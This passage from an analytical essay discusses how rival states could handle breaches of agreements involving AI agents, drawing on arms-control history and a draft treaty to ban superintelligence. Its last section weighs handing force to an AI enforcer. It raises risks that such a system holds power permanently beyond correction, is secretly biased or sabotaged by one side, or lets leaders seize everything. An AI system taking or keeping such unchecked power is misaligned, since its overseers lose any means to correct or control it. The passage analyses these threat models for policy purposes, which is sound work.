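The traditional response to a breach is to suspend the same obligation that the other side broke, but this is the worst response for Rule 2. B would have to start probing A's grid, and it would keep what it learned even if A turned out not to have broken the rule. Suspending Rule 1 is easier to reverse because B's ships can stop giving way and later resume, but a mistake in the meantime could cause a collision.

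Publicizing a breach is less powerful than it seems. Iklé thought world opinion weak because people soon forget. Roberts adds that even allies may doubt the evidence, as many did when the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. States that a breach doesn't threaten may also be unwilling to help punish it. Such reluctance could divide a coalition if only some of its members depend on the strait.

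B can also respond with closer inspection. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with too few inspections to cover every period. The game ends when the inspector finds a violation, which suits cases where a known violator faces much tighter surveillance afterwards. An innocent side loses little from closer inspection, which may also clear it.

### How arms-control treaties handled suspected breaches

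The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where the United States and the Soviet Union could privately raise questions about compliance. The commission could not impose anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* quotes Richard Perle, an American defence official, who called the commission "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" when the real problem, in his view, was violations.

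Perle's complaint fits its most famous case. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. In 1983 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, although an internal note of December 1986 acknowledged the violation. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, the Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1988, first offered to turn the site into a space research centre, and admitted the violation a year later. Dismantling began in spring 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

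Arms Control Wonk (2019) attributes this result to Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for the new treaty, so the penalty that worked was the prospect of losing a future agreement. It worked slowly, and only because the radar was huge, took years to build and could do no harm until it was finished, whereas a probe of B's grid would be over in minutes.

In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) rejected the suspension as legally invalid, and the United States responded by suspending the same obligations. According to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*, it stopped its regular data exchanges in March. In June it also began withholding routine notifications and missile-launch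 data and refusing inspections on its territory. It kept to the limits on the weapons themselves and described its measures as reversible. The response prevented a one-sided flow of information without starting an arms race, but Russia still refused to comply, as Iklé would have predicted of a restorative measure.

For AI, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban superintelligence, sets out a series of steps:

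1. A state that suspects a breach notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If this does not settle the matter, a council of 15 states can order an inspection by majority vote. The accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
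4. As a last resort, states may sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware. They must publicly state when they will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on this council but no veto. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping the promise not to retaliate after an attack on its own data centres. The draft also allows states to skip earlier steps in an emergency, and a state that fears a decisive breach would treat almost any strong suspicion as an emergency.

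These steps are also too slow for AI agents. An agent that acts once a second takes 432,000 actions in the five days allowed for an explanation. A and B could add an automatic first step that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as slowing both ships or blocking the suspected agent's connection for an hour. Meanwhile, duty officers would talk over a line like the planned US-China incident channel. If they could not clear up the matter, both sides would submit their sealed recordings to the arbitrator, and software could pay out the deposit after the ruling. A human would have to decide on any step that might injure people or would be hard to reverse.

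### Handing force to an AI enforcer

All these penalties become useless if one side grows too strong to punish. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay from July 2026, proposes that rivals solve this by giving up their weapons to an AI system that enforces their agreement. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens an established one. The author credits the central idea to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, and calls the essay speculative.

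Fearon and Powell point out that states fight even when some settlement would suit both sides better. People inside a country can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. The American states created a government above themselves, but rival powers have never found an institution they would trust with that much force. One argument is that an AI system could be different, because it might come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

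In the earlier example of Powell's problem, the deal to split the channel 60 to 40 fails because A will demand more once its new fleet arrives. If the enforcer controlled both fleets, A could not demand more, and B would have no reason to attack today.

The essay argues that such a deal requires AI systems that can work it out and people who trust those systems. The deal could fail if countries forbade their AI systems to bargain, or if each side valued the other's losses for their own sake, though the author considers the second case contrived. Incompatible goals alone would not prevent a deal, because both sides would still do better with a lottery weighted by their strength than with a destructive fight. The author expects people to trust the systems because armies and economies will depend increasingly on AI, so leaders would already rely on the systems that negotiate the deal and explain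 why it beats the alternative.

One objection is that the enforcer would become a ruler. Nobody could impose a loss on it, so the deterrence condition would not restrain it. The author accepts that such a system could hold power forever, since it would not die and would have no outside rivals, but replies that it needs a monopoly only on force, and that the parties could leave matters such as cultural change open. But if its goals were wrong, or it misread its rules, nobody could take that force back.

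The deal would also make the balance of power on the day it was signed permanent. In the example, B would keep 40% of the channel long after its strength had fallen to 10%. B would accept the deal for that reason, but the deal would preserve an unjust division just as firmly. The author agrees that the settlement would serve whoever held power at the time. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders instead of countries, the leaders of the major powers could permanently take everything from everyone else.

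Finally, one side could sabotage the enforcer while helping to build it. The author concedes this and adds that every verification method needs verifying too. The author responds that advanced AI systems could train the enforcer together, inspect each other's weights or keep them in joint custody, and that the sides need only enough certainty to prefer the deal to the alternative.

How confident a side must be that the enforcer is honest depends on the cost of war. In the same example, where war costs each side 10, B gets 400 from the split if the enforcer is honest and 390 from fighting today. If B gets nothing from an enforcer that A has secretly biased, it should accept only if the chance of sabotage is below 2.5%. If war cost each side 200, fighting would be worth only 200 to B, and B could accept a risk of almost 50%. The author's reply is therefore most convincing when war would be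 ruinous. Even then, leaders would have to take an irreversible step based on tests that might miss a hidden flaw.

A commenter on the essay doubted that the parties would get that far, because as the stakes rise, each side may find the possibility of losing intolerable, and "the situation ends in fire". The commenter also wanted an argument that AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the risk of one side taking everything. According to the essay, faster change makes commitment problems worse, but higher stakes put more pressure on states to negotiate. The author expects small agreements to lead quickly to larger ones but does not estimate when the first could begin, and acknowledges that one side may gain a decisive advantage before then.
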